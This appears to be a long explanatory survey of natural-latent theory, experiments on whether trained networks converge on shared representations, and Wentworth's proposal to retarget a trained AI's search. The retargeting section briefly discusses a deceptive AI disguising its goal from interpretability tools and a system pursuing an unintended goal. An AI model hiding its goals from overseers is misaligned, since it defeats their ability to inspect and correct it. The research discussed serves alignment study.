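The first step was to resample a stochastic natural latent Λ, such as the temperature, by replacing it with a new value Λ′ drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. In the bathroom, this means looking only at the mirror and picking a temperature that fits. Someone who knows the state of the mirror then learns nothing more about Λ′ from the skin, so one of the two redundancy conditions holds exactly.

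The other conditions should still hold approximately. A day earlier, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) had claimed to prove this for redundancy in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. If both redundancy errors of the original latent were at most ε, the remaining redundancy error of the new one would be at most 9ε.

The second step was to improve Λ′ until it was Pareto optimal, meaning that no further change could reduce one of its three errors without increasing another. The pair used calculus to work out what such a latent must look like, and were surprised to find that it behaved as in the exact case. Whenever two values of the latent were both possible given the same data, they led to the same forecast, so merging them lost nothing. After all such mergers, which the pair call coarse-graining, X₂ completely determined the latent. In the bathroom, the many possible temperatures would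 probably merge into two ranges, one where the mirror fogs and one where it doesn't.

The proof addressed only whether a Pareto-optimal latent exists, not how to find one. The second step also depended on the first. In numerical experiments, latents that were Pareto optimal but didn't satisfy one condition exactly often lacked the structure needed for merging.

### Where the 9 came from

KL divergence is awkward to use in a proof like this because it isn't a distance. The divergence from P to R can be far greater than the divergence from P to Q plus the divergence from Q to R, so the pair tried to replace KL divergence with something that behaves like a distance.

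They began by shrinking all the errors with a new latent, which copies Λ with a small probability p and otherwise equals a fixed symbol that carries no information. This multiplies every error by exactly p, so a bound that holds for tiny errors also holds for large ones.

For tiny errors, they argued, the KL divergence is almost equal to

2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

which is twice the squared Hellinger distance. Apart from the factor of two, this is the ordinary squared distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. The direct route between the two distributions they wanted to compare could then be no longer than a route with two stops on the way. Each of its three legs had a length of at most √(ε/2), so the whole route was at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε.

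Numerical searches at the time suggested that the true limit was about 8ε, and perhaps 4ε with a more careful statement. Jeremy Gillen, the first reader to comment, wrote that the shrinking trick felt like magic and made him suspicious, but that everything else made sense.

### The invalid step

In October 2025, Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported a mistake under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The Hellinger distance approximation is accurate if the ratio of P(x) to Q(x) is close to 1; both being small isn't enough. The shrinking trick shrinks both by the same factor, so their ratio never changes.

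For example, suppose an event has a probability of z under P and z/100 under Q. As z approaches zero, the KL divergence and its approximation both approach zero, but the divergence remains about 2.2 times as large as the approximation. If the probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000 instead of 100, it remains about 4.2 times as large, and this ratio grows without limit as the factor between the probabilities increases.

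Gillen and Harwood found a counterexample first, and it led them to the mistake. In their example, resampling increased the error more than tenfold. Such cases involve extreme probabilities, and one version in the discussion used values as small as 10⁻⁹¹. Wentworth and Lorell had come across similar cases in their searches and dismissed them as rounding errors. Gillen also thought at first that his was a rounding error, and he spent a full day looking for it in his code. He and Harwood then switched to software that calculates with symbols instead of rounded decimals, and the counterexample still held.

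A simpler invented case shows how resampling can go wrong. A switch is on half the time. When it is off, a lamp is always dark. When it is on, the lamp lights all but one time in a million. If the lamp is lit, a neighbour tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, writes "lit" on a page. Otherwise the page stays blank. The lamp is X₁, the switch is X₂, and the page is the latent.

Someone who can see the lamp learns nothing more about the page from the switch, so one redundancy error is zero. Someone who knows only that the switch is on gives a blank page a probability of about one half. If the lamp has failed, the page is certain to be blank, and their forecast is off by one bit. This happens once in two million cases, so the average error is half a millionth of a bit.

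If we resample the page from the switch alone, it reads "lit" about half the time when the switch is on, whether or not the lamp works. The page can therefore read "lit" while the lamp is dark, which was impossible before. Someone who sees a dark lamp is almost certain that the switch is off. If the page then reads "lit", they learn that the switch is on, which gives them about 20 bits of information. This happens only one time in four million, but it raises the average error to 5.1 millionths of a bit.

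The error has grown by a factor of 10.2, but the theorem allowed at most 9. The factor is 15 if the lamp fails once in a billion times and 20 if it fails once in a trillion, and no constant can replace the 9. The theorem assumed that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, but giving the impossible combinations a tiny enough probability hardly changes these figures.

A commenter later suggested the same explanation for the failure in general. KL divergence averages over the original distribution, so a combination that was almost impossible there barely affects it. After resampling, that combination may be much more common, and it contributes in full to the new error.

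### What fell with the proof, and what did not

Wentworth and Lorell checked the code and the algebra and conceded within days. They thought it more than 80 per cent likely that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

The September paper was not part of that chunk. Its main theorem follows from a few rules for combining causal graphs, which the paper proves in an appendix. The converse follows from letting Bob use the raw data. Neither proof uses resampling or converts a stochastic latent into a deterministic one. Anyone who finds a deterministic natural latent can still rely on the translation theorem.

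The pair no longer had a reason to think they could drop the stochastic definition without losing generality. In August they had expected to mostly abandon it and base nearly all their later work on the new result. Without a proof, some systems might have had excellent stochastic latents but no good deterministic ones, and the translation theorem would not have applied to them.

The counterexample refuted one way of proving the conjecture, but the conjecture itself was still plausible. In the lamp example, the state of the lamp is a very good deterministic natural latent. It mediates perfectly, and knowing the state of the switch leaves only about a hundred-thousandth of a bit of uncertainty about it. Gillen spent much of the following week searching for a counterexample to the conjecture itself. In every case he tried, the best deterministic latent had at most twice the error of the best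 stochastic one.

### Partial repairs

In the same discussion, Wentworth and Lorell proved a weaker result with some help from a language model. Resampling the latent from one part of the data forces a distribution to satisfy one of the two redundancy conditions. They showed that the KL divergence from the original distribution after forcing both conditions in turn is at most the sum of the divergences from forcing each one separately. Because the divergence is always measured from the original distribution, combinations that only the resampling makes likely do no harm. They hoped that a similar rule would hold for any causal graphs, but Lorell soon found numerical counterexamples.

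On 31 October, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, rescued the resampling step by measuring errors differently. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average M:

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two distributions equally and can't exceed one bit. Its square root is a true distance, so the direct distance between two distributions is again at most the total distance through intermediate ones. With this measure, every error of the resampled latent is at most five times the sum of the original latent's three errors. In the lamp example, the redundancy error grows by a factor of about 1.8, however rarely the lamp fails.

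But the rest of the August argument used KL divergence, and Lorell wasn't sure whether to switch the whole theory over. One reader thought KL divergence was the right measure because it gives the expected number of extra bits needed to encode the world using the wrong distribution. If minds converge on certain abstractions because they make prediction efficient, a theory of abstraction should measure that loss of efficiency.

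Gillen and Harwood approached the conjecture from the other end and looked for deterministic latents that always exist. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, describes two. A latent that copies X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is the uncertainty H(X₁ | X₂). A latent that never changes is perfectly redundant, and its only error is the shared information I(X₁;X₂) that it misses. So any two variables have a deterministic latent with a total error of at most

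min[ I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁ | X₂), H(X₂ | X₁) ]

When each variable is a single toss of the coin from the bag, a latent that copies one toss has an error of 0.68 bits, and one that ignores both tosses has an error of 0.32 bits. In the family of distributions that Gillen tested, the best deterministic latent nearly always copied one variable if the two were closely linked and ignored both otherwise.

Harwood hoped to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than this minimum, which would prove the conjecture. That can't be true for all pairs of variables. In the earlier example of the two pictures, the shared green lines are a latent with no error, while copying one picture or ignoring both leaves an error of many bits. The approach is more promising for variables with only two possible values, which can't contain both a shared part and a private part. The two researchers took up that case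 in January 2026, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*.

### The proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof of the conjecture. He had spent about a month having language models write it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

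The theorem covers any two variables with finitely many values. For every latent L, there is a function N of the two variables such that

I(X₁;X₂ | N) + H(N | X₁) + H(N | X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁;X₂ | L) + I(L;X₂ | X₁) + I(L;X₁ | X₂) ]

The left side adds up the deterministic errors of N, and the right side adds up the stochastic errors of L. The constant C is the same for all systems, and was 1,771 in Lorell's proof.

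No comparably clear account of the main idea exists. Lorell didn't write the argument out in prose because he considered it unfit for human readers, and he hadn't looked closely at how it worked. A language model's description of an improved version lists maximal correlation among its tools, meaning the strongest possible correlation between a function of one variable and a function of the other. When a reader asked why such a simple statement had no simple proof, Lorell had no answer but hoped a shorter proof would reveal the reason.

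Lean can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. One reader had his own formal version of the conjecture, written without AI before Lorell's announcement. He connected Lorell's proof to it with a little extra code, and a stricter checking program accepted the result. Others read the definitions and found them correct. The theorem is therefore very probably true, although no person has yet explained why.

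Readers then used language models to reduce the constant, first to 698 and later to 96. A reader also proved that the smallest possible value is at least 1.948, which is higher than the value of about 1.84 that Lorell's numerical tests had suggested.

The size of the constant determines whether the theorem is useful for a given system. For the twenty tosses, the kind of coin has a total stochastic error of 0.0054 bits. With a constant of 1,771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error below 9.6 bits. That bound is useless, since a latent that ignores the coin altogether has an error of only 0.995 bits. With a constant of 96, the bound falls to 0.52 bits. A deterministic latent that records whether at least five of the first ten tosses landed heads has an actual error of about 0.02 bits.

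One reader wanted a separate bound on each error instead of one on their sum. The simplest version, in which the deterministic latent has to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. Suppose somebody tosses a coin from the bag twice and, with probability one tenth, writes down the first result. This note reduces the information shared by the tosses from 0.320 to 0.288 bits on average, but adds 0.068 bits of redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't use chance in this way. If it ignores both tosses, it leaves all 0.320 bits, and any other deterministic latent has at least 0.68 bits of redundancy error, ten times as much as the note. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of writing the note approaches zero.

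Another formal proof extends the theorem to any number of variables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. It covers latents that any single variable reveals and latents that need all the variables but one. The reader who produced it had used a great deal of computing on the problem but doubted that it was especially important for the wider programme. A year earlier, Wentworth and Lorell had said that the problem was holding up their work. Both views are reasonable, because the theorem removes a worry about which definition to use but doesn't find the latent or relax any of the conditions on translation.

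### Condensation: concepts as a filing system

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation arrives at shared concepts through a different problem, how to store several variables so that one can look up any of them efficiently. Each piece of information goes into a file labeled with the variables it helps to reconstruct. The files serve as latent variables.

In an invented example, weather stations 1 and 2 are in the same valley, and station 3 is across the mountains. Each station's record reflects the season and its own local noise, and the records from stations 1 and 2 also reflect the valley's weather.

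| Contents | Label | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Stations 1, 2 and 3 | 2 bits |
| Weather in the valley | Stations 1 and 2 | 1 bit |
| Local noise | One file for each station | 3 bits each |

Reconstructing station 1's record takes 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 bits, station 3's takes 5, and all three together take 12. These equal the entropies of the records, so no bits are wasted whichever records someone needs. Storing the three records separately would take 17 bits. A single compressed archive could be as small as 12 bits, but someone who needs only station 3's record might have to unpack all of it.

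For two variables, this leads back to natural latents. Let S be the shared file, computed from the data, and let each private file add only what S leaves out. The wasted bits are then

- H(S | X₁) when someone looks up X₁,
- H(S | X₂) when someone looks up X₂, and
- I(X₁;X₂ | S) when someone looks up both.

These are the three errors of a deterministic natural latent. A filing system for two variables is perfect if and only if its shared file is an exact natural latent. Two people with perfect systems must have equivalent shared files. The bound in the 2026 theorem is therefore also a bound on wasted storage.

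With three or more variables, condensation describes more of the structure. The weather stations have no natural latent over all three records, because the season is the only thing that every record reveals, and stations 1 and 2 still share the valley's weather once the season is known. Wentworth and Lorell's test rejects the season as a summary of the whole system, though it would accept the season and the valley's weather together for stations 1 and 2. Condensation keeps both concepts and records which stations each one concerns. It can also rank filing systems by how much they waste, even when none is perfect.

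The two theories also differ in which minds they compare. Wentworth and Lorell want Alice's concept to be recoverable from any mediator, including Bob's complete record of ten tosses. Condensation covers agreement only between people who file efficiently, which excludes Bob because his record, as a shared file, would waste 4.69 bits whenever someone looked up the other ten tosses. Both theories still assume that Alice and Bob start with the same probabilities and the same list of variables, and both measure the bits that someone must read, not the work of decoding them.

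## 2024–2026: whether trained networks keep the same information

Two real minds may not start with the same probabilities and variables, so the claim that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries also needs experiments. The 2023 review *Natural Abstractions* objected that hardly any had been done. Since then, researchers outside Wentworth's programme have compared dozens of trained neural networks, mainly to test whether those trained on text and those trained on images represent the world in similar ways.

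A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two networks' embeddings can agree in several ways, and people often treat evidence for one kind of agreement as evidence for another.

| Finding | What researchers check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similar geometry | Whether inputs that are close together in one network are close together in the other | Two networks that copy every pixel agree perfectly, though neither has discarded anything |
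| Translatability | Whether some function turns one network's embedding of an input into the other's | The function may exist even if the networks arrange their inputs differently |
| A shared natural latent | Whether both networks contain a variable that passes the mediation and redundancy tests | The rest of the two embeddings may have nothing in common |

The example of coins drawn from a bag shows how some of these findings can hold without the others. Suppose one network's embedding is the record of the first ten tosses, and another's is the same record in a reversible code that gives similar records very different numbers. Anyone who has the code can translate perfectly between the two embeddings, but their geometry is different. Now suppose each network instead stores the kind of coin along with a thousand random numbers of its own. Both contain the natural latent, but the random numbers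 determine which embeddings are close together, and nobody can translate one complete embedding into the other.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known experiments measured the geometry of networks' embeddings. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their embeddings converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall, with the training data as the shadows.

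"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) compared 78 image networks with different designs, training methods and datasets. The networks that did well on a standard set of visual tasks had similar embeddings, while the weaker ones' embeddings varied more.

They then compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten pictures whose embeddings were closest to it in the image network. For its caption, they found the ten closest captions in the language model, and counted how many of those belonged to the same ten pictures. For n pairs and k neighbours, the score is

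(1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

where A(i) and B(i) are the two sets of neighbours of pair i. A score of 1 means that the networks agree on every neighbour. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, chance alone gives about 0.01.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the image networks. But the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a major difference.

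They also offered an idealised explanation. Imagine a world made of separate events, and networks that learn which events tend to occur together. Such a network can place its embeddings so that the similarity of two events equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

PMI(a,b) = log₂( P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

If thunder and lightning each occur in 1 per cent of all moments and occur together in 0.5 per cent, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The PMI is the same whether an observer records the events as pictures or as words, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the words end up with the same geometry.

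The argument requires every event to have its own picture and its own word. If one word covers both a drizzle and a downpour, the statistics of the words differ from those of the pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this problem, noting that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and no description fully conveys a total solar eclipse. They suggested that two networks can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. In a preliminary test, language models agreed better with image networks when the captions were more detailed.

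That limit makes the hypothesis more like Wentworth's. In Alice's and Bob's drawings, only the green lines had to match.

Huh and colleagues suggested that networks converge because fewer solutions work when a network has to solve many tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training tends to produce simple ones. They also mentioned that researchers often want AI systems to resemble people and build whatever runs well on the available hardware, which could cause convergence that has little to do with reality.

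### How much agreement is due to chance

Larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. A common measure of similarity, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the complete tables of similarities between inputs. Ideally it would be zero for unrelated networks. But for two sets of purely random embeddings, with d numbers for each of n inputs, it is about

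d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.2 for embeddings of 256 numbers and 0.89 for embeddings of 8,192. Networks with longer embeddings therefore score higher by chance.

Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

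To measure these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the real score s using the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

If s is below τ, the calibrated score is zero. A real score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

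Across 204 pairs of an image network and a language model, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The corrected scores also no longer rose systematically with model size. The nearest-neighbour score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The more capable networks were more alike in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them.

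Gröger and colleagues called this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the contrast is hard to interpret because the neighbour and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

The neighbours in these experiments may not have been very near, because the collections were small. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten closest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with much larger collections, which offered both networks better neighbours. For an image network, the nearest neighbour might then be a car photographed from the same angle, while for a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car, so the two wouldn't match even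 though both are reasonable.

| Neighbours counted | Agreement among 1,024 pairs | Agreement among 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Even the lowest of these scores is far above chance. But two networks with the same geometry would agree at every level of detail. When Koepke and colleagues measured agreement over the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten pictures, it stayed about the same as the collection grew. They concluded that image and language networks share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

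They also argued that this explains Gröger and colleagues' result. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1 per cent of the collection, so the "local" agreement that remained after the correction was itself agreement on broad categories.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't require a language model to know the angle of a photograph when the caption never mentions it. Agreement on broad categories is roughly what we would expect if networks share only the information their inputs share. But missing information in the captions can't fully explain the lack of detailed agreement, because Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions didn't produce it either. Agreement on broad categories is also a modest result, since almost any useful way of arranging pictures will separate cars from dogs.

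Networks that worked with the same kind of data agreed much more closely, and their agreement stayed high as the collection grew. This suggests that the kind of data a network receives strongly affects which details it keeps.

Researchers disagree about whether better language models still agree more with image models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off for recent models in the original test. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. It also found that separately trained image and language models can agree more than models trained together to match pictures with text. But the separately trained models still agreed much less than two models that handle the same kind of data.

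### Translating text embeddings without a dictionary

Translation between embeddings began with word embeddings. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues built bilingual dictionaries without using any translated text. They trained word embeddings separately for each language, then looked for a mapping that aligned one set with the other. The method worked even for distant languages such as English and Chinese.

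Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something similar for whole passages of text. They collected a million embeddings from each of two embedding models, which place passages with similar meanings close together. The two sets came from different passages, so no embedding in one had a counterpart in the other. They then trained a translator, a neural network that converts embeddings into a common space and from there into either model's space.

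Without matching pairs, the researchers needed other ways to tell a good translation from a bad one. They trained other networks to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and rewarded the translator when those networks failed. An embedding translated into the other model's space and back had to end up near where it started. Translation also had to preserve how similar passages were to one another. Without this last requirement, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91 per cent to zero.

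To test the translator, Jha and colleagues translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same passage. Three of their five text models shared a base network, and those three models' embeddings almost always matched without translation. Comparing embeddings directly never worked better than guessing for models with different base networks, so the results for those models are more interesting.

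| Test material | Passages to choose from | Correct match came first |
|---|---|---|
| Text from Wikipedia | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Patient records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia text, to or from CLIP (a model trained partly on images) | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The translators were trained only on the Wikipedia text, not on tweets or patient records. Even for the patient records, the correct match ranked far closer to the top of the list, on average, than expected by chance.

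These results are strong evidence that text models have similar geometry, because a translator that never sees a matching pair has nothing else to rely on. They are weaker evidence about how much information two models share, because picking one passage out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits, while most of these embeddings contain 768 numbers. The translated embeddings were close but not identical to the real ones, though they did preserve some of the content. For some pairs of models, the researchers used them to recover information from as many as 80 per cent of a sample of company emails.

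The experiment doesn't test the conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem, because Jha and colleagues didn't divide the passages into parts or test what the embeddings leave out. The translator could work just as well between two models that both stored many useless details of the text.

### A proof for linear networks

Networks that behave identically can have different internal geometry. Consider a two-layer network that has to output its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, unchanged. The first layer can multiply them by any nonzero numbers a₁ and a₂, as long as the second layer divides them by the same numbers. The embedding between the layers is (a₁x₁, a₂x₂). If a₁ is 10 and a₂ is 1, changing x₁ moves the embedding ten times as far as changing x₂ by the same amount. In another network with the same outputs, a₁ and a₂ may be equal, so both changes move the embedding equally far.

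Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* why training can still lead such networks to the same geometry. Their proof covers deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. It also allows fixed layers before and after the linear ones, which represent the rest of a larger network. The two networks may differ in width and depth, and may receive their inputs in different forms, as long as each form can be converted into the other without loss. After training, every layer of one network has the same geometry as every layer of the other, up to an overall scale.

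The reason lies in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which adjusts a network's weights after each small random sample of data. Individual samples pull the weights in different directions, and SGD has a slight bias towards solutions where these pulls are weak. In the two-layer example, if the inputs are equally variable and the training targets contain equal amounts of random noise, the average squared pull is proportional to

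a₁² + a₂² + 1/a₁² + 1/a₂²

This is about 102 when a₁ is 10 and a₂ is 1. Its smallest value is 4, when both are 1, so the bias favours treating the inputs equally.

Suppose a second network receives x₁ in units that make its values three times as large. By the same calculation, this network also ends up giving the original inputs equal weight, so the change of units doesn't affect the geometry.

Ziyin and Chuang list at least six ways to break this agreement:

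- Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes the geometry depend on the form of the input. If weight decay makes the choice instead of the bias in SGD, the second network gives x₁ about 1.7 times as much weight as x₂.
- Changing the targets changes the geometry. If the targets for x₁ are three times as large for one network, it gives x₁ three times as much weight.
- If training follows a perfectly smooth path without random samples, the geometry depends on the starting weights.
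- Training may stall before it reaches the best solution.
- One network's data may contain useful features that the other's lacks.
- The shared solution may be so sensitive to small changes in the weights that SGD can't settle there.

The first two cases matter most for whether different observers would agree. In the ideal case, two networks with different senses can still arrive at the same geometry, as long as their senses carry the same information and they don't have to predict different things. In practice, engineers often use weight decay, which may make the geometry depend on the senses as well.

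The theorem also concerns only geometry. In the two-layer example, both networks keep all of x₁ and x₂, so neither discards any detail. Ziyin and Chuang note that real networks score only about 0.2 on a measure where their linear networks would score 1, and that the proof has not yet been extended to realistic networks.

According to *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), nobody had proved the hypothesis for the self-supervised methods used in practice, in which networks learn from data without human labels. The paper sets out to prove it for networks that learn by predicting one embedding from another. It also presents a text network with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that agreed better with image networks than language models 660 times its size did. If that result holds up, the choice of training task can matter more than network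 size, the factor Huh and colleagues had emphasised.

### What a direct test would involve

None of these experiments tests for a natural latent. No published study appears to have checked the mediation and redundancy conditions directly in a trained network.

Captioned pictures would be a reasonable first test case, with the picture as one part and the caption as the other. Suppose researchers find that a signal in a network stands for a broad category, such as "dog on a beach". To test redundancy, they could measure how well the picture and the caption each predict the signal on their own. To test mediation, they could check whether the picture still helps predict the caption once the signal is known.

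The broad categories that Koepke and colleagues found might do well on redundancy, since both networks agree on them. They would probably fail mediation, because a caption and its picture often share finer details, such as that there are two dogs or that one is black. A natural latent would have to include every such detail, and a nearest-neighbour score can't show whether a network has included them.

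Researchers would then need to repeat the test on other networks and check whether they can recover the signal found in one network from the others. They would also need good predictors, because a predictor that finds no remaining link between picture and caption may be too weak to detect one. Failing to find a link is therefore only limited evidence for mediation.

### The structure of the world or shared human data

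Even if two networks did share a natural latent, that fact wouldn't explain why. In Wentworth's view, the explanation lies in the world, and the structure of the predictor's mind hardly matters. A person, a machine and an alien trying to predict a gas would all have the same few useful quantities to work with.

Critics reply that the observer contributes more than this suggests. Even for a gas, a physicist has to decide which differences between detailed states to ignore, and an observer who could follow single molecules might choose differently. The laws for one scale also don't always turn smoothly into the laws for another, so a mind that collected data at every scale might end up with a patchwork of concepts, as physicists have.

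The senses also affect which information is kept. Koepke and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each organism lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists of temperature differences, and a bat's of echoes.

The critics' main argument is that neural networks agree because they all learn from data people made. Photographs, text and computer code record the world at a human scale, and people chose what to record. People also chose what satellite images and medical scans show, by designing the instruments and deciding where to point them. Adding more datasets, they argue, gives a fuller picture of what people measure but doesn't show what a mind with other instruments would find.

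Researchers also risk counting only the successes. They have found edge and curve detectors in many image networks. These detectors are close to the best way of describing small patches of an image, and people recognise them easily. The same networks also contain single units that respond to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and researchers have much less reason to expect that mixture in other networks.

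The experiments fit this explanation fairly well. Networks learn the most similar representations when they receive the same kind of data, and text embeddings are harder to translate when the text is unfamiliar. Ziyin and Chuang cite a finding that networks trained on unrelated data don't learn similar representations at all. But Wentworth would expect this too, because unrelated data have nothing in common to summarise. A network's failure to learn a concept that is absent from its data doesn't show that the concept is a human invention.

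Training a network on data from people doesn't guarantee that it will learn the concepts people use. Networks trained to classify photographs often rely on texture where people rely on shape, even though people took the photographs and labeled them.

Defenders of natural abstractions accept that observers influence their maps, but argue that the world still limits which maps work. Anyone can define the centre of the American population as the point with half the people on either side, but knowing that point helps to predict very little, whereas knowing a gas's pressure helps to predict its behaviour in a huge range of situations. A critic can answer that this depends on which predictions one counts, since one can always invent more quantities that depend on the population centre. The concept "ana", which suited only someone who wanted a peculiar kind of DNA string, raises the same problem.

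With natural latents, observers can still disagree only about how to divide the world into parts and what probabilities to assign, which depends on their senses and interests. A bat and a camera may divide the same room into such different parts that the translation theorem doesn't apply to them.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary the structure of the world and the shared source of data independently. A simulated world would make this possible, because the experimenters could decide whether it contains a natural latent. They could then train networks with different sensors. In some runs, a single program would choose which moments to record and how to label them, as people do for real training data. In the others, each network would receive an unselected stream from its own sensors. The two explanations make different predictions:

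| | One program selects and labels all the data | Each network receives its own unselected data |
|---|---|---|
| The world contains a natural latent | Both explanations predict agreement | Only the structure of the world predicts agreement |
| The world contains no natural latent | Only shared data predicts agreement | Neither predicts agreement |

The experimenters should measure agreement by checking whether they can recover the same latent from each network, since similar geometry could have other causes. The top right cell matters most. If networks with different sensors and no common teacher still learned the latent, shared human data couldn't be the only reason for convergence. If they agreed only when the same program had prepared their data, the agreement among today's networks would be weak evidence of how a very different mind would see the world. If both causes contribute, the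 difference between the columns would show how much the common teacher adds.

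## 2022–2026: finding goals inside systems and using them

The grid robot in the earlier example had a 30-bit rule for reaching cells and an 8-bit target. If the robot stores the two separately, someone who finds the target can rewrite it and send the robot to any other cell. In 2022 Wentworth proposed finding and rewriting the targets of trained AI systems in the same way.

Developers train a neural network by rewarding its outputs, and they don't write a goal into it. This leaves them with two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that is safe to pursue. Inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues that goal, and not some other goal that happened to earn the same rewards. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth addressed the second. He assumed that researchers had excellent interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what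 the signals inside a network mean. They would then take three steps:

1. Find the system's own concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends".
2. Find the general search process that the system uses to solve problems.
3. Make that concept the target of the search.

Wentworth called this "Just Retarget the Search". He offered it as a baseline for judging more complicated schemes, and listed several problems with it. Researchers would probably have to write the target by combining several of the system's concepts. They would have to keep resetting the target during training, so that the system didn't become capable while it had the wrong goal. He also wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

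### Whether the search comes apart from its target

The proposal fails if the system has no general search process. The first commenter thought this likely, because searching is slow. A network that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of its skill lies in which plans it generates. Changing how it evaluates plans wouldn't help much if it never generates one that suits the new goal.

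Another reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised shortcuts for judging whether a move leads to a win. Someone could change its goal to collecting as many pawns as possible, but its shortcuts and tables of solved endgames would be useless for that.

Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. For example, a maze-solving program can estimate the remaining distance to any destination by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. He expected trained systems to contain general methods for producing such estimates.

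He also thought that people have a search process that others retarget all the time. For example, over a couple of years, one of his acquaintances had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and set moderation policies for a website. The commenter asked which search the researchers would change, since anyone carrying out a plan also searches for ways to complete each part of it. Wentworth would change only the outermost search. A retargeted party planner could still look up a caterer's phone number, but only if a party served the new goal.

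The commenter accepted that a trained system could be built like this, but expected real ones to be more closely fitted to their training tasks. If so, a retargeted system might work but perform much worse than specialised systems. How much that matters depends on how strongly AI systems compete, and readers disagreed about that too.

### Whether anyone can read the goal and replace it

The second assumption is that researchers can read the system's goal reliably. A tool that detects only a few of the system's thoughts wouldn't let anyone retarget its search. It would still help in the commenter's alternative, where two AI systems debate and one points out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. A deceptive system might also disguise its goal. One suggested remedy is to run the tools from the start of training, before the system is capable enough to hide it.

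The third assumption is that the system has a concept matching what people want. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that such concepts may be very fuzzy, even if a weak version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. A fuzzy concept may be good enough for recognising ordinary examples of what a user intends. Searching for the highest-scoring plan requires a more accurate concept, since an unusual plan may score highly only because the concept is wrong about unusual plans. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem would help only if "what the user intends" were a natural latent, and nobody has established that.

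Wentworth defended the proposal by arguing that other alignment methods would suffer from the same failures. Without natural abstractions, for example, interpretability might not work. He added that a system without a general search process might not be dangerous. Both points make the proposal a reasonable baseline, but they aren't evidence that its assumptions hold. To check those assumptions, researchers first need a way to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal.

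### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues quantified Dennett's intentional stance with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

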